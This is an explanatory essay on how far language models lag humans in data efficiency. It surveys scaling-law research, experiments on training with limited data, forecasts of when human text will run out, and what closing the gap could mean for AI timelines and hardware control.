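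The main evidence is a phenomenon called grokking. A small network trained on arithmetic problems may soon memorize all of them while still failing on new ones. If training continues long enough, it sometimes starts solving new ones, because it has replaced the memorized answers with a general method. This is more likely with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so makes memorizing harder. Gwern thinks the same process could explain why people forget most of what they read and why children go through phases of making strange mistakes.

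Grokking takes a long time even on tiny problems, and nobody has shown that it scales to ordinary language. Gwern himself considers the proposal unlikely. But testing it might be affordable. By the $6ND$ rule, a hundred passes over 200 million tokens with a 100-trillion-parameter network would take about a third as much computation as training Llama 3.1 405B. Memory would be a bigger problem, because the parameters alone would fill 200 terabytes at two bytes each.

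### Where the formula can mislead

Gwern's idea conflicts with the Chinchilla formula, but the formula describes only one way of training. It was fitted to models trained with standard settings and almost no repeated text. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the formula's data penalty to both a limited sample of text and a limited number of training steps. In a single pass, the number of steps grows with the amount of text, so the formula can't be used to predict how much more a model could learn from longer training on the same text.

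The formula also assumes that a larger model is always better. With standard training on a small amount of text, larger models eventually do worse because they overfit, improving on the training text while their predictions of new text get worse. An infinitely large model with standard training might do very badly, and one with better training might do much better than the formula predicts.

Another problem is that the formula adds the two penalties separately, which implies that extra text lowers the loss equally for small and large models. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 100 to 400 million tokens of text, and found that extra text helped the large models more. A small model can't use everything in the text it already has, so more text does little for it.

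Formulas in which model size and data interact fitted the results better. The simplest one Xu and colleagues tried had half the error of the Chinchilla formula. If we repeat the derivation above with it, the most data that infinite model size can save falls to a factor of a little over 2. The formula in *Skaling* (2026) also links size and data, and on one large set of results its error when extrapolating to larger models was about a third of Chinchilla's.

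The 20-to-1 rule has held up better than the predicted losses. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice on how to divide a budget is robust. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions of loss get worse the further they go beyond the computation used in the fitted runs, so they should be least reliable for an infinitely large model. The factor of 7 to 8.5 fairly summarizes how ordinary training behaves, but it doesn't limit what other training methods could do.

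### Fixed text and unlimited computation

Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford looked for better methods in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They began with the standard approach on 200 million tokens of web text, and added parameters and passes over the text for as long as either helped. Eventually, adding more of either made the results worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers had chosen the best number of passes for each.

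Stronger weight decay fixed this. The largest models did best with about 30 times the usual weight decay, and the loss then fell steadily as models grew. The 1.4-billion-parameter model matched what the standard approach would achieve with 2.09 times as much text. Extrapolating the trend to infinitely large models raised that figure only to 2.29.

Ensembles helped more. An ensemble is a group of models that start from different random parameters, train separately and average their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better together than a single infinitely large model was predicted to do. One explanation is that text usually contains several clues to what comes next, and each model tends to rely on only some of them. Separately trained models rely on different clues, so their average uses more of them.

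The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters and reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75. Their headline figure of 5.17 is for infinitely many infinitely large models. It is less certain because it depends on extrapolating a curve fitted to the results of another fitted curve.

An ensemble takes a lot of computation to run because every model in it has to process every token. Distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another, can reduce that computation. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single model on a mixture of that text and the original. The single model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement and took an eighth of the computation to run.

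They also tried their methods on an already trained model, Llama 3.2 3B. An ensemble of eight copies, each trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests. One copy with ordinary training on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent. But ordinary training on the 4 billion tokens gave 30.6 percent, and updating the parameters after smaller batches of text raised that to 34.5 percent, so some of the apparent need for 73 billion tokens came from poorly chosen settings.

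### The Slowrun benchmark

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turns the same problem into a competition. Every entrant gets the same 100 million tokens of web text, about as much language as an average eleven-year-old has heard, and can use any amount of computation. The entry with the lowest loss on new text wins. By March 2026, within a few weeks of the start, an ensemble of ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much text.

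Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, raised the saving to 12.9. They treated an ensemble as a crude approximation to the ideal Bayesian learner, with each model as one hypothesis, and looked for a cheaper way to produce many good hypotheses:

- **Snapshots.** Training each member of an ensemble from scratch wastes computation. Instead, they raised and lowered the learning rate every two passes and saved a copy of the model each time the rate reached its lowest point. The high rates made successive copies differ, and weight decay rose as the learning rate fell, to help each copy settle.
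- **Chain distillation.** Each new copy learned from the text and also from the full predictions of the copy before it. The text shows only which token came next, while the earlier copy's predictions also show which other tokens were plausible.
- **Learned weights.** They used a small amount of separate text to decide how much each copy should count. The method often favoured copies that were worse individually but made different mistakes from the rest.

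With 256 passes in total, this gave 128 copies and a saving of about 12. With 960 passes from five starting points, it gave 480 copies and the saving of 12.9. Without chain distillation, the smaller version lost more than half of its advantage over an ordinary ensemble.

The gains in data efficiency carried over to tests of knowledge and reasoning, but the models still performed poorly. The largest ensemble correctly answered 49 percent of a set of school science questions, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. Many eleven-year-olds would do better, though they have also had science lessons.

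Other methods give smaller gains. Xu and colleagues used ordinary training with strong weight decay, and also had models predict the next token with some of the preceding tokens hidden. Hiding tokens discourages a model from relying on accidental details of the text, and it improved the models about as much as training on 1.3 times as much data would have.

These recipes share several features with Gwern's proposal, including strong weight decay, far more parameters than usual for the amount of text and, in *q0*, a learning rate that rises and falls. They produced steady gains, with no sudden change in how well the models generalized. But they are a weak test of his idea, because the Slowrun models have 18 parameters per token of text, while an adult's brain has over 500,000 connections per token of language.

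### Repetition helps less with more text

Leading developers have trillions of tokens, so gains from training on 100 million may not help them much. The four-pass rule of thumb comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, but research from 2026 suggests that the right number of passes varies widely.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form, their law is

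$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

where $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of extra passes and $P$ measures how harmful repetition is. Another pass reduces the penalty for data but increases the one for overfitting, which is worst for large models with little text. Eventually a pass does more harm than good.

For training on 500 million tokens with a fixed amount of computation, the Chinchilla formula gave 700 million parameters and ten passes over the data, which led to a perplexity of 20.4. A new, more detailed law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which led to 17.7.

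Raising weight decay to ten times the standard value reduced $P$ by about 70 percent. It also made models slightly worse when they read each text only once, so developers with plenty of new text had little reason to look for this benefit. The sample efficiency of existing models therefore partly reflects settings that suit abundant data.

Qin and colleagues measured how much repetition can ever be worth. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that the benefit levels off, however many passes the model makes. The ceiling, as a multiple of the original text, is

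$$R^* = K\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{-0.42} N^{-0.41}$$

where $K$ is a fitted constant. A ceiling of 4 means that unlimited repetition is worth as much as four more collections of new text of the same size. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives these values:

| Parameters | Unique text | Most that repetition can add |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 4.0 times the text |
| 3 billion | 60 billion tokens | 2.1 times |
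| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.6 times |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion tokens | 0.2 times |

All rows but the top one are extrapolations, and the last is for a model more than a thousand times larger than the largest they trained. If the trend holds, a developer with a trillion-parameter model and 20 trillion tokens could gain the equivalent of at most 4 trillion more tokens by repeating the text.

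The exponents also show that the amount of text matters more here than the size of the model, because the two appearances of $N$ almost cancel. The ceiling falls by a factor of about 2.6 each time the text grows tenfold, so extra passes are most valuable on amounts of text like those a child receives.

Kim and colleagues are more optimistic than Qin and colleagues. Their data savings stayed roughly constant between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and they predict that this will continue. The two results may be compatible, because Qin and colleagues studied repetition and paraphrasing but not ensembles, which produced much of Kim and colleagues' gain. Nobody has tested this by training a large ensemble on trillions of tokens.

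### The remaining gap and the price of closing it

Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 84,000 times as much language as the average twenty-year-old has received. The table shows how much of that gap would remain if each saving applied in full.

| Method | Less text needed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble trained by Kim and colleagues | 3.75 times | 22,000 |
| Kim and colleagues, extrapolated to unlimited computation | 5.17 times | 16,000 |
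| Infinite size, by the Chinchilla formula | 7.1 to 8.5 times | 9,900 to 12,000 |
| Mandal and colleagues, 960 passes | 12.9 times | 6,500 |

The savings can't simply be multiplied together, because they overlap (an ensemble is already a way of using more parameters) and are measured against different baselines. Kim and colleagues compared their methods with a standard approach that already made the best use of repeated passes, which makes their savings look smaller than Slowrun's. Even so, closing the gap would take more than four successive gains, each as large as the entire Slowrun saving. Patel is right that making current models bigger won't close the gap, and the other known ways of using more computation won't either.

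The known methods also require much more computation. Processing 100 million tokens 960 times takes about 74 times as much computation as reading 1.29 billion tokens once with a model of the same size. Mandal and colleagues also pass each token through a third of the model's layers five times, which more than doubles that figure. Additional passes soon add little. Going from 256 passes to 960 took almost four times the computation but increased the reduction in data needed only from about 12-fold to 12.9-fold. Running all 128 copies from the smaller version takes 128 times as much computation as running one, although 16 copies do nearly as well.

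Developers may accept the extra computing costs anyway. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining computation grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by about 3 percent.

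## What happens when new human text runs out

There is good evidence that public text will run short within a few years, but much less that the shortage will force developers to build a learner that needs only as much data as a person. Some people expect the shortage to close the data gap. They argue that developers had little reason to improve sample efficiency while text was plentiful, but will have to find a better way of learning once they have used it all, and could find one quickly.

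### How much text there is

The standard estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, forecast when language models would use up the supply, and they revised the forecast in 2024. They estimated that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At 4 bytes per token, that gives

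$$\frac{250 \text{ billion} \times 7{,}000}{4} \approx 440 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

The number of pages could be from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. After allowing for uncertainty in all the inputs, the central estimate is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is useless for training. Based on filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers can use 10 to 40 percent of it without making models much worse, which leaves 51 to 204 trillion tokens. But developers can also train on good text several times. Adjusting for both quality and repetition, Villalobos and colleagues put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

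"Will we run out of data?" (2024) projects that developers will be using all public human-written text by 2028, with an 80 percent chance that the date falls between 2026 and 2032. Training a compute-optimal model on that much text would take about $5 \times 10^{28}$ arithmetic operations. The projected date is 2027 if developers train on somewhat more text than is compute-optimal, as they often do to keep models small.

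Newer figures fit this forecast. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from mid-2025, as the largest training run of known size, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. It also finds that the computation used in the largest runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years, which again gives 2028.

Leading developers have mostly stopped publishing the size of their training sets, so a direct comparison for 2026 isn't possible. Llama 4 Scout, from spring 2025, was trained on 40 trillion tokens, about 13 percent of the effective stock of 300 trillion. Epoch AI's estimates of training set growth range from 2.4 to 3.7 times a year. At those rates, the largest sets would reach 300 trillion tokens between autumn 2026 and summer 2027. The actual date is probably later, because Meta's count includes images and because developers are shifting computation to reinforcement learning,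 which needs less human text. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, concludes that human text might run out before 2030 but that data in general probably won't.

New writing won't do much to change this. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web grows by 0 to 10 percent a year, and a growing share of the new pages isn't written by people. Jassem (2026) reports in *Creeping AI* that one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation.

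### An earlier shortage

Developers have already run out of high-quality text as Epoch AI defined it in 2022. Epoch counted about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality, roughly half of them from books, scientific papers and other curated sources, and predicted that developers would use them up before 2026, most likely in 2024. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024.

Researchers eased the shortage mostly by using text that people had previously dismissed, not by finding a new way of learning. They found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than curated text, which raised the estimated stock of high-quality text fivefold. They also found that they could train a model on the same text several times with little loss, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. This repetition improves sample efficiency a little.

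This is only one case, and developers can't discover the web as a source of text a second time. But it shows that when text is scarce, they favor the easiest fix, which is unlikely to be a learner that matches human sample efficiency.

### Data from other places

The table compares the main sources of additional data with Llama 4 Scout's training set. The figures for text, images and video are from Villalobos and colleagues, who count an image or a second of video as 30 tokens. None of the web figures are adjusted for filtering.

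| Source | Trillions of tokens | Multiple of Llama 4 Scout's training set |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 | 3.3 |
| All web pages that search engines index | 510 | 13 |
| The whole web, including private messages | 3,100 | 78 |
| Images on the web | 300 | 7.5 |
| Video on the web | 1,350 | 34 |
| A year of typing by 10 million people | 93 | 2.3 |
| A year of output from OpenAI's models, at the rate of early 2024 | 49 | 1.2 |
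| A million used books | 0.1 | 0.0025 |

Private messages and closed platforms hold the most text, but using it would seriously violate privacy, and competing companies control it. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that even if a developer could get all of it, the shortage would come only about a year and a half later.

Paying people to write more would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, because the 10 million typists would have to write 40 words a minute for eight hours every day of the year. Developers therefore pay for small amounts of expert work, such as the solutions and grading criteria that Patel describes.

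Developers are also buying old books. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up used books in bulk", 2026) reports orders of between 1,000 and a million books and a fivefold rise in booksellers' sales within months. At 75,000 words each, a million books contain only 100 billion tokens. They may be worth buying for their quality or for facts missing from the web, but they can't supply as much text as the web does.

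Estimates of how much data images and video could add vary widely. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought there were too few images and videos to prevent a shortage. A year later, *AI in 2030* estimated that images, video and audio could increase the stock of public data tenfold or more. Either could be right, because there is no natural way to convert an amount of video into an equivalent amount of text. The bigger problem is that networks have so far learned less from video than from text.

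Governments are trying to increase the supply too. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese accounts for only 1.3 percent of web content and that Beijing plans to build national datasets for AI by 2028. A learner that could use what it read in English to answer in Chinese would need those datasets much less. Gaber and colleagues found that models of up to 7 billion parameters do this poorly, so the shortage of Chinese data comes partly from a failure to generalize.

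None of these sources makes a model more sample-efficient. They postpone the shortage, and so reduce the pressure to find a better learner.

### Text that models write

Synthetic data, which is text that a model has written for training, is harder to classify because its status depends on where the writing model got its knowledge. If a model trained on 40 trillion tokens writes textbooks for a smaller student model, the student benefits indirectly from that data, as the BabyLM entries with teachers did from their teachers' data. But if the writing model was trained only on text that the student also has, the student can improve only by getting more out of that text. This is a real gain in sample efficiency, but it requires more computation.

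In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2025), Zitong Yang and colleagues searched a collection of text for pairs of related documents and trained a model to write one document of a pair when given the other. They used this model to write a large number of new documents, then trained a second model, with 3 billion parameters, on the old and new text together. The second model did better than one trained with the same amount of computation on repeats of the original text. The improvement was roughly half of what they got from training on 20 times as much real text.

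This probably works partly because a rewritten document rewords the same facts, which helped in the experiments on invented biographies. The new documents can also spell out connections that the originals left implicit. But they can't add facts that the original text didn't contain or imply, and half the benefit of 20 times as much text is small compared with the data gap.

Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained repeatedly on model output produced more uniform and less realistic results. Mixing in human text reduces the problem, but this is harder if developers can't tell which web pages people wrote. *AI in 2030* adds that a model's output reflects what the model has already learned, so training on it may not teach some important abilities.

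Synthetic data works best where a program can check it, as with attempts at mathematics problems. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that DeepSeek used only tens of millions of tokens of human problems and answers to train its R1 model to reason, while the model generated trillions of tokens of attempts. This phase used almost as little human text as a mathematics degree. But R1 had already been pretrained on trillions of tokens, and it generated millions of failed solutions, far more than a student writes.

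In mathematics and programming, developers can replace scarce human text with computation, even if their models don't learn the way people do. A shortage of text might therefore not slow progress in these fields. It would matter more in subjects where answers can't be checked quickly.

### Practice and experience

Developers could also let models learn from the results of their own actions. David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaZero project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue for this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They say that developers have nearly exhausted the human data that can still improve a strong model, and that future systems will learn mostly from their own interactions over months or years. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by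 working with a proof checker.

Most of the practice that models get today is narrower. Sutskever told Patel that, from what he hears, every company has a team building new reinforcement learning environments, and that these teams inadvertently take inspiration from the tests their company wants to do well on. If so, better scores are weak evidence that a model now learns faster.

Practice gives a model more data but doesn't by itself make it learn more from each example. AlphaProof needed a thousand new proofs for each one it started with, which is feasible because checking a proof takes a computer little work. But a drug trial takes years, and a robot learning to handle plates breaks real ones when it drops them. Developers can't generate unlimited experience of this kind, however much they spend on chips.

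For this reason, learning from the real world would create more pressure for sample efficiency than running out of web pages would. Villalobos and colleagues think AI will probably have to learn this way at some point to surpass what people know about the world. A company that wanted an AI system to run a laboratory would benefit greatly from one that could learn from ten experiments, and more text wouldn't be a good substitute.

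### The search for a better learner

Sutskever thinks the field is already moving from scaling back to research, this time with much bigger computers. He describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, when people tried many ideas to see what worked, and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling because they knew that more data and computation would give them a better model, whereas research might give them nothing. But he says data is "very clearly finite", and he doesn't think another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

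Investors have started to fund AI that learns from much less data. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory founded in late 2025, raised \$180 million in January 2026 to develop it. The laboratory estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as data-efficient as current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. The lower figure is close to the 84,000-fold gap between Llama 3.1 and an average twenty-year-old, while the higher figure is closer to the gap for a young child. The founders are considering new loss functions and possibly a replacement for gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting parameters during training.

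The same article describes Core Automation, which Jerry Tworek founded after leaving OpenAI. Tworek wants models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. He says he left because OpenAI no longer prioritized this kind of fundamental research. That suggests the prospect of a text shortage had not yet changed research priorities at one of the largest developers.

Sequoia, an investor in Flapping Airplanes, says of the internet that "we've run out of it" and that data, not computation, is now the bottleneck. By Epoch AI's estimate, Llama 4 Scout used about an eighth of the effective stock of human text, so the claim was premature when that model was trained. Sequoia also has a reason to describe data as scarce, because Flapping Airplanes sells data efficiency.

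In October 2026, Flapping Airplanes raised another \$1 billion at a \$6 billion valuation. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that the company had no product yet and had been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. Asher Spector, a co-founder, said the company expects demand for AI to outpace the supply of both chips and data, and that getting 10 percent more out of each chip would be very valuable. That gain would be in compute efficiency, and the article includes no measurement of how much less data the company's methods need.

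Other new laboratories are pursuing related goals. LeCun's AMI Labs, which works on learning from video, raised about \$1 billion in March, and a company called Flourish was seeking about \$500 million for brain-inspired AI that uses less energy. These sums are large for research without a product, but small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that *AI in 2030* projects developers will need for computing hardware by 2030 if current trends continue.

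The best public results are still far short of the goals. The Slowrun experiments reduced the text needed by a factor of 12.9, mainly with ensembles and repeated passes. That factor would have to grow nearly eightfold to reach Tworek's target, and nearly 8,000-fold to reach the lower of Flapping Airplanes' figures.

### Why developers may keep using more data

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that pretraining was still producing gains and that reinforcement learning was now improving with scale in the same way. He has held since 2017 that progress depends mainly on a few factors, including the amount of computation and the amount and breadth of data, and that clever new methods matter little. In 2023, he gave a 10 percent chance that a lack of data would halt progress. His company has invested heavily in scaling, which gives him an interest in this view, but he also sees results that outsiders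 don't.

Some researchers still use more text to save computation. Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition*, from May 2026, describes a method in which a model reads and predicts groups of neighbouring tokens during the first 20 to 40 percent of training. In one comparison, a model trained this way reached the same loss as an ordinarily trained one in less time, but used 2 trillion tokens instead of 1.05 trillion. That makes it about half as sample-efficient, which is sensible only if computing time is scarcer than text.

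After developers have used all the text, they can still improve models by making them larger. By the Chinchilla formula, an infinitely large model does as well as a compute-optimal one trained on 7.1 to 8.5 times as much text. Compute-optimal training takes computation in proportion to the square of the amount of text, so this gain is equivalent to a further 50- to 72-fold increase in computation. Villalobos and colleagues estimate up to about a hundredfold. If computation grew fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase would take nearly three years, although each step would bring less improvement than the last.

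Developers also don't need to match human sample efficiency to keep scaling up. If computation grows fivefold a year, compute-optimal training needs about 2.2 times as much text each year, because $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$. A method that cut the need for text by a factor of 12.9 would therefore cover about three years of growth, if it worked on trillions of tokens. Villalobos and colleagues mean this kind of continued growth when they predict that efforts to overcome the shortage will succeed. They expect scarcity to attract money to synthetic data, other kinds of data and data efficiency. That is no reason to expect a gain of 10,000-fold or more.

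The shortage is a reason to look for a better learner, but it isn't evidence that one is close. Companies have wanted cheap fusion power for decades, but that demand is little help in predicting when they will get it. More money and more researchers do raise the chance of finding a better learner, and the brain shows that one is possible. But developers can postpone that riskier search if ensembles, synthetic text and larger models can sustain progress for another few years.

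### What a fast closing would look like

Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods have reduced the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that improvement came entirely from needing less data, closing an 84,000-fold gap at the same rate would take about 12 years. If it came equally from needing less data and fewer parameters, closing the gap would take about 25 years. The estimate is uncertain, and at the top of its range the 12 years would fall to 6.

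If the gap were closing much faster, experiments like Slowrun should show it. A model trained on 100 million tokens would match an ordinary one trained on 10 billion, a hundredfold reduction in data, and a further gain of similar size would follow within a year or two. The 100 million tokens would have to include all the human text used to train any teacher model or any model that generated training text. The reduction would also have to hold as the amount of text grew, since Qin and colleagues found that the benefit of repetition shrinks.

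Models trained on only as many words as a child hears still do little better than chance on tests of world knowledge and can't learn a new task from a prompt. If one of them began to do well on those tests and learn tasks from prompts, without help from a larger model, that would be far stronger evidence than another small drop in loss on web text, which wouldn't be enough. A model whose word learning sped up the way children's does in Frank's study would also be much stronger evidence than a lower loss.

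A company might keep such a method secret, so the lack of public results doesn't prove that nobody has one. The company would find it harder to hide a drop in spending, since it would no longer need to hire so many experts or buy millions of used books.

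## What the gap implies about how near and how sudden dangerous AI is

The data gap alone doesn't imply any date for dangerous AI. People's conclusions depend on how hard they think it is to find a more sample-efficient learner, how much computation they expect such a learner to use, and whether they think dangerous AI requires one.

### A missing ingredient that nobody knows how to find

Bouchard's *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists data efficiency as one of six unsolved problems, along with hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones), continual learning, learning from video, generalization and reliability. She argues that AGI requires solving all six, that language models have made no progress on any of them, and that larger models won't help. If she is right, the time until AGI depends on how long it takes to solve all six.

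Her requirement that AGI learn efficiently has a practical basis. Scientists, managers and journalists regularly face situations with few precedents, and a system that needs thousands of examples wouldn't get them in time.

The argument is weakest where it infers "far away" from "nobody knows how". Bouchard herself says the time needed is hard to predict, which is a reason to be uncertain about late dates as well as early ones. Some of the six problems may also share a solution. For example, a method that learned lasting skills from a few examples would solve much of continual learning too.

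Her November 2025 claim of no progress now looks wrong, at least for generalization, given GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Her point about data efficiency has held up better, since developers still hire experts to teach models each skill.

### A missing ingredient that may be simple

Sutskever and Albert Gu (in *More learning, less data*) both take human learning as proof that a more sample-efficient method exists. Byrnes also thinks this method is fairly simple and needs very little computation, which makes its existence alarming.

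He argues that the brain's design is simple, citing the small genome and the wide range of problems the brain can solve. Human brains evolved little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet humans with the same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. A brain that relied on a long list of special-purpose tricks would be unlikely to invent all of these.

If such a method exists, we might expect someone to have found it already. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where the potential profits are huge, but he gives a few exceptions, including Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. He also used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that could go unsolved for decades and still have an elegant solution. A language model has since done much of the work of proving the hypothesis, which weakens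 the comparison. Byrnes expects language models to be no more than a helpful tool in the search for a better learner, as programming libraries are.

He expects the jump to be sudden because of how the new method would learn. A language model imitates human text, so it becomes useful early. A brain-like learner would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess. For most of its development it would be worse than existing models at anything people pay for, and few would notice it. Once it could reach human-level understanding on its own, developers could quickly take it further by making it larger and faster and running many copies.

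Byrnes guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years that the *AI 2027* scenario forecasts. The jump he describes doesn't require AI systems that improve themselves, although they could make it faster.

A half-finished version of this learner would probably attract more attention than Byrnes expects. Companies already want models that need 100 times less data, and one that achieved this in robotics alone would be worth a lot of money long before it could do science. AlphaZero is also a favourable example for his view, because it could play millions of games with exact rules and a clear winner, whereas running a company has no exact rules or clear winner. Byrnes replies to arguments for gradual progress that something would have to hold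 the new method back between its first successes and superintelligence, and that he can't see what would, but slow feedback from the real world might.

### Would a gaming card be enough?

Byrnes guesses that training his learner would take a thousandth of the computation developers were using for language models in 2022. Chinchilla, from that year, took about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train, and a thousandth of that is $6 \times 10^{20}$. A gaming card that managed $10^{14}$ operations a second would do that many in about ten weeks.

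Other estimates are far higher. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that a human lifetime of learning uses $10^{24}$ operations, which would take the same card over 300 years. A commenter under Byrnes's post suggests $3 \times 10^{23}$. Another commenter points out that storing 100 trillion connections at one byte each takes 100 terabytes, thousands of times more memory than a gaming card has.

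The table combines these figures with the language an average person receives by age twenty. The person's operations include those used for seeing and moving as well as for language.

| Learner | Tokens of language | Operations | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by Davidson and colleagues' estimate | 180 million | $10^{24}$ | $5.6 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Byrnes's brain-like learner, given a person's share of language | 180 million | $6 \times 10^{20}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{12}$ |
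| Llama 3.1 405B | 15 trillion | $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ |

Llama received 84,000 times as much language as a person but, by the higher estimate of the brain's computation, used only 36 times as much computation. The brain would then use about 2,300 times as much computation per token, and people's sample efficiency could come from that extra computation. If Byrnes is right, the brain gets far more from each token with about the same computation, and today's methods are extremely inefficient.

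The two estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of 1,700 but assume the same number of words, so counting words can't show which is right. Byrnes's case for modest hardware therefore depends on neuroscience and gets little support from the data gap.

### Known methods that cost computation

Knoche thinks most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. He expects developers to close the rest mainly with methods they already know, such as world models, replayed experience, synthetic data and larger networks. Most of these save data by using more computation. If he is right, no one will train AGI on a gaming graphics card, and governments that control large data centres will keep some control over who can build it.

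Progress would also be uneven, fastest where computation can easily replace data, as in programming, and slower in work that requires models to remember and adapt over months. Superhuman AI programmers would probably arrive well before a system that could learn any job.

The higher estimate of the brain's computation supports this view, but even the largest saving in the Slowrun experiments would leave a gap of several thousandfold. Also, not every improvement requires more computation, since training on moving patterns before text saved both text and computation.

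Control of hardware could weaken even if Byrnes is wrong about gaming cards. The commenter who put a human lifetime at $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations estimated that renting that much computation cost about \$200,000 in 2025 and would cost about \$30,000 five years later. If someone found a method as efficient as the brain, thousands of organisations could afford to use it. Another commenter suggests that limits on computation might speed up the search for such a method, because laboratories that couldn't build larger models would have to look for better ones.

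Hardware control is therefore most useful while developers rely on today's methods. It is also more useful for controlling training than for controlling the use of a finished model, which can be much smaller than the systems used to produce it.

### One training run, billions of sessions

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that AI companies can tolerate being "ludicrously inefficient". He imagines a person with a learning disability who has to read every public repository on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, before becoming a competent programmer. Training that person would make no sense, because they would finish near retirement and could then work on only one project at a time. A model can read all that code in one training run and then use the skill in billions of sessions.

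This argument has a limit, which a simple calculation makes clear. Let $F$ be the cost of teaching a model a skill, $w$ what a person charges for a task and $c$ the cost of having the model do it. Teaching the skill pays off after

$$n = \frac{F}{w-c}$$

tasks. Suppose the teaching costs \$20 million, a person charges \$52 and the model costs \$2. The company breaks even after 400,000 tasks, which is easy for routine bookkeeping but impossible for a job that comes up twice a year. If the model needed a tenth as much data and the cost fell in proportion, 40,000 tasks would be enough. So sample efficiency does matter to an AI company, because it determines how rare a task can be and still be worth automating.

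Patel accepts that many jobs include problems nobody can train for in advance. He would bet that overall demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in mid-2026, largely because AI makes their work more valuable.

Amodei expects fewer exceptions. In February 2026, he told Patel that he was 90 percent confident of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and that he expected models to handle programming from start to finish within one or two years. His main doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, though he was almost sure that models would manage this too.

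He also relies on models' ability to learn from a prompt. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* questions how much this closes the gap, and asks whether learning to drive, spotting the rule in a puzzle and settling into a new job are the same skill. If they aren't, a model could match people at puzzles and still adapt poorly to a new job. The evidence for efficient learning from prompts comes mostly from languages, rankings and games, while a job takes months to learn.

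Patel thinks open models stay within about four months of the leading closed ones because competitors can train on a leading model's answers and so copy much of what it learned from its data. If so, one company is unlikely to get far ahead for long while data drives progress. A secret learning method would be harder to copy from a model's answers.

### Using slow learners to find a fast one

AI companies don't have to teach today's models every job. Patel describes their plan as automating AI research first, then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. If the plan works, dangerous AI could arrive soon and suddenly even though current models learn slowly.

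Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) sets out the most detailed case for this. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects three stages:

- Developers improve current methods until a company could make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers.
- The systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing many more chips, and find a learner at least as sample-efficient as a person.
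- That learner picks up ordinary jobs. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, it would have over 300 years of experience to learn from.

Forethought guesses that AI would then learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year. Companies might refuse to share their data, but they could have a model trained on it for their own use only, and a company that did so would put pressure on its competitors to do the same.

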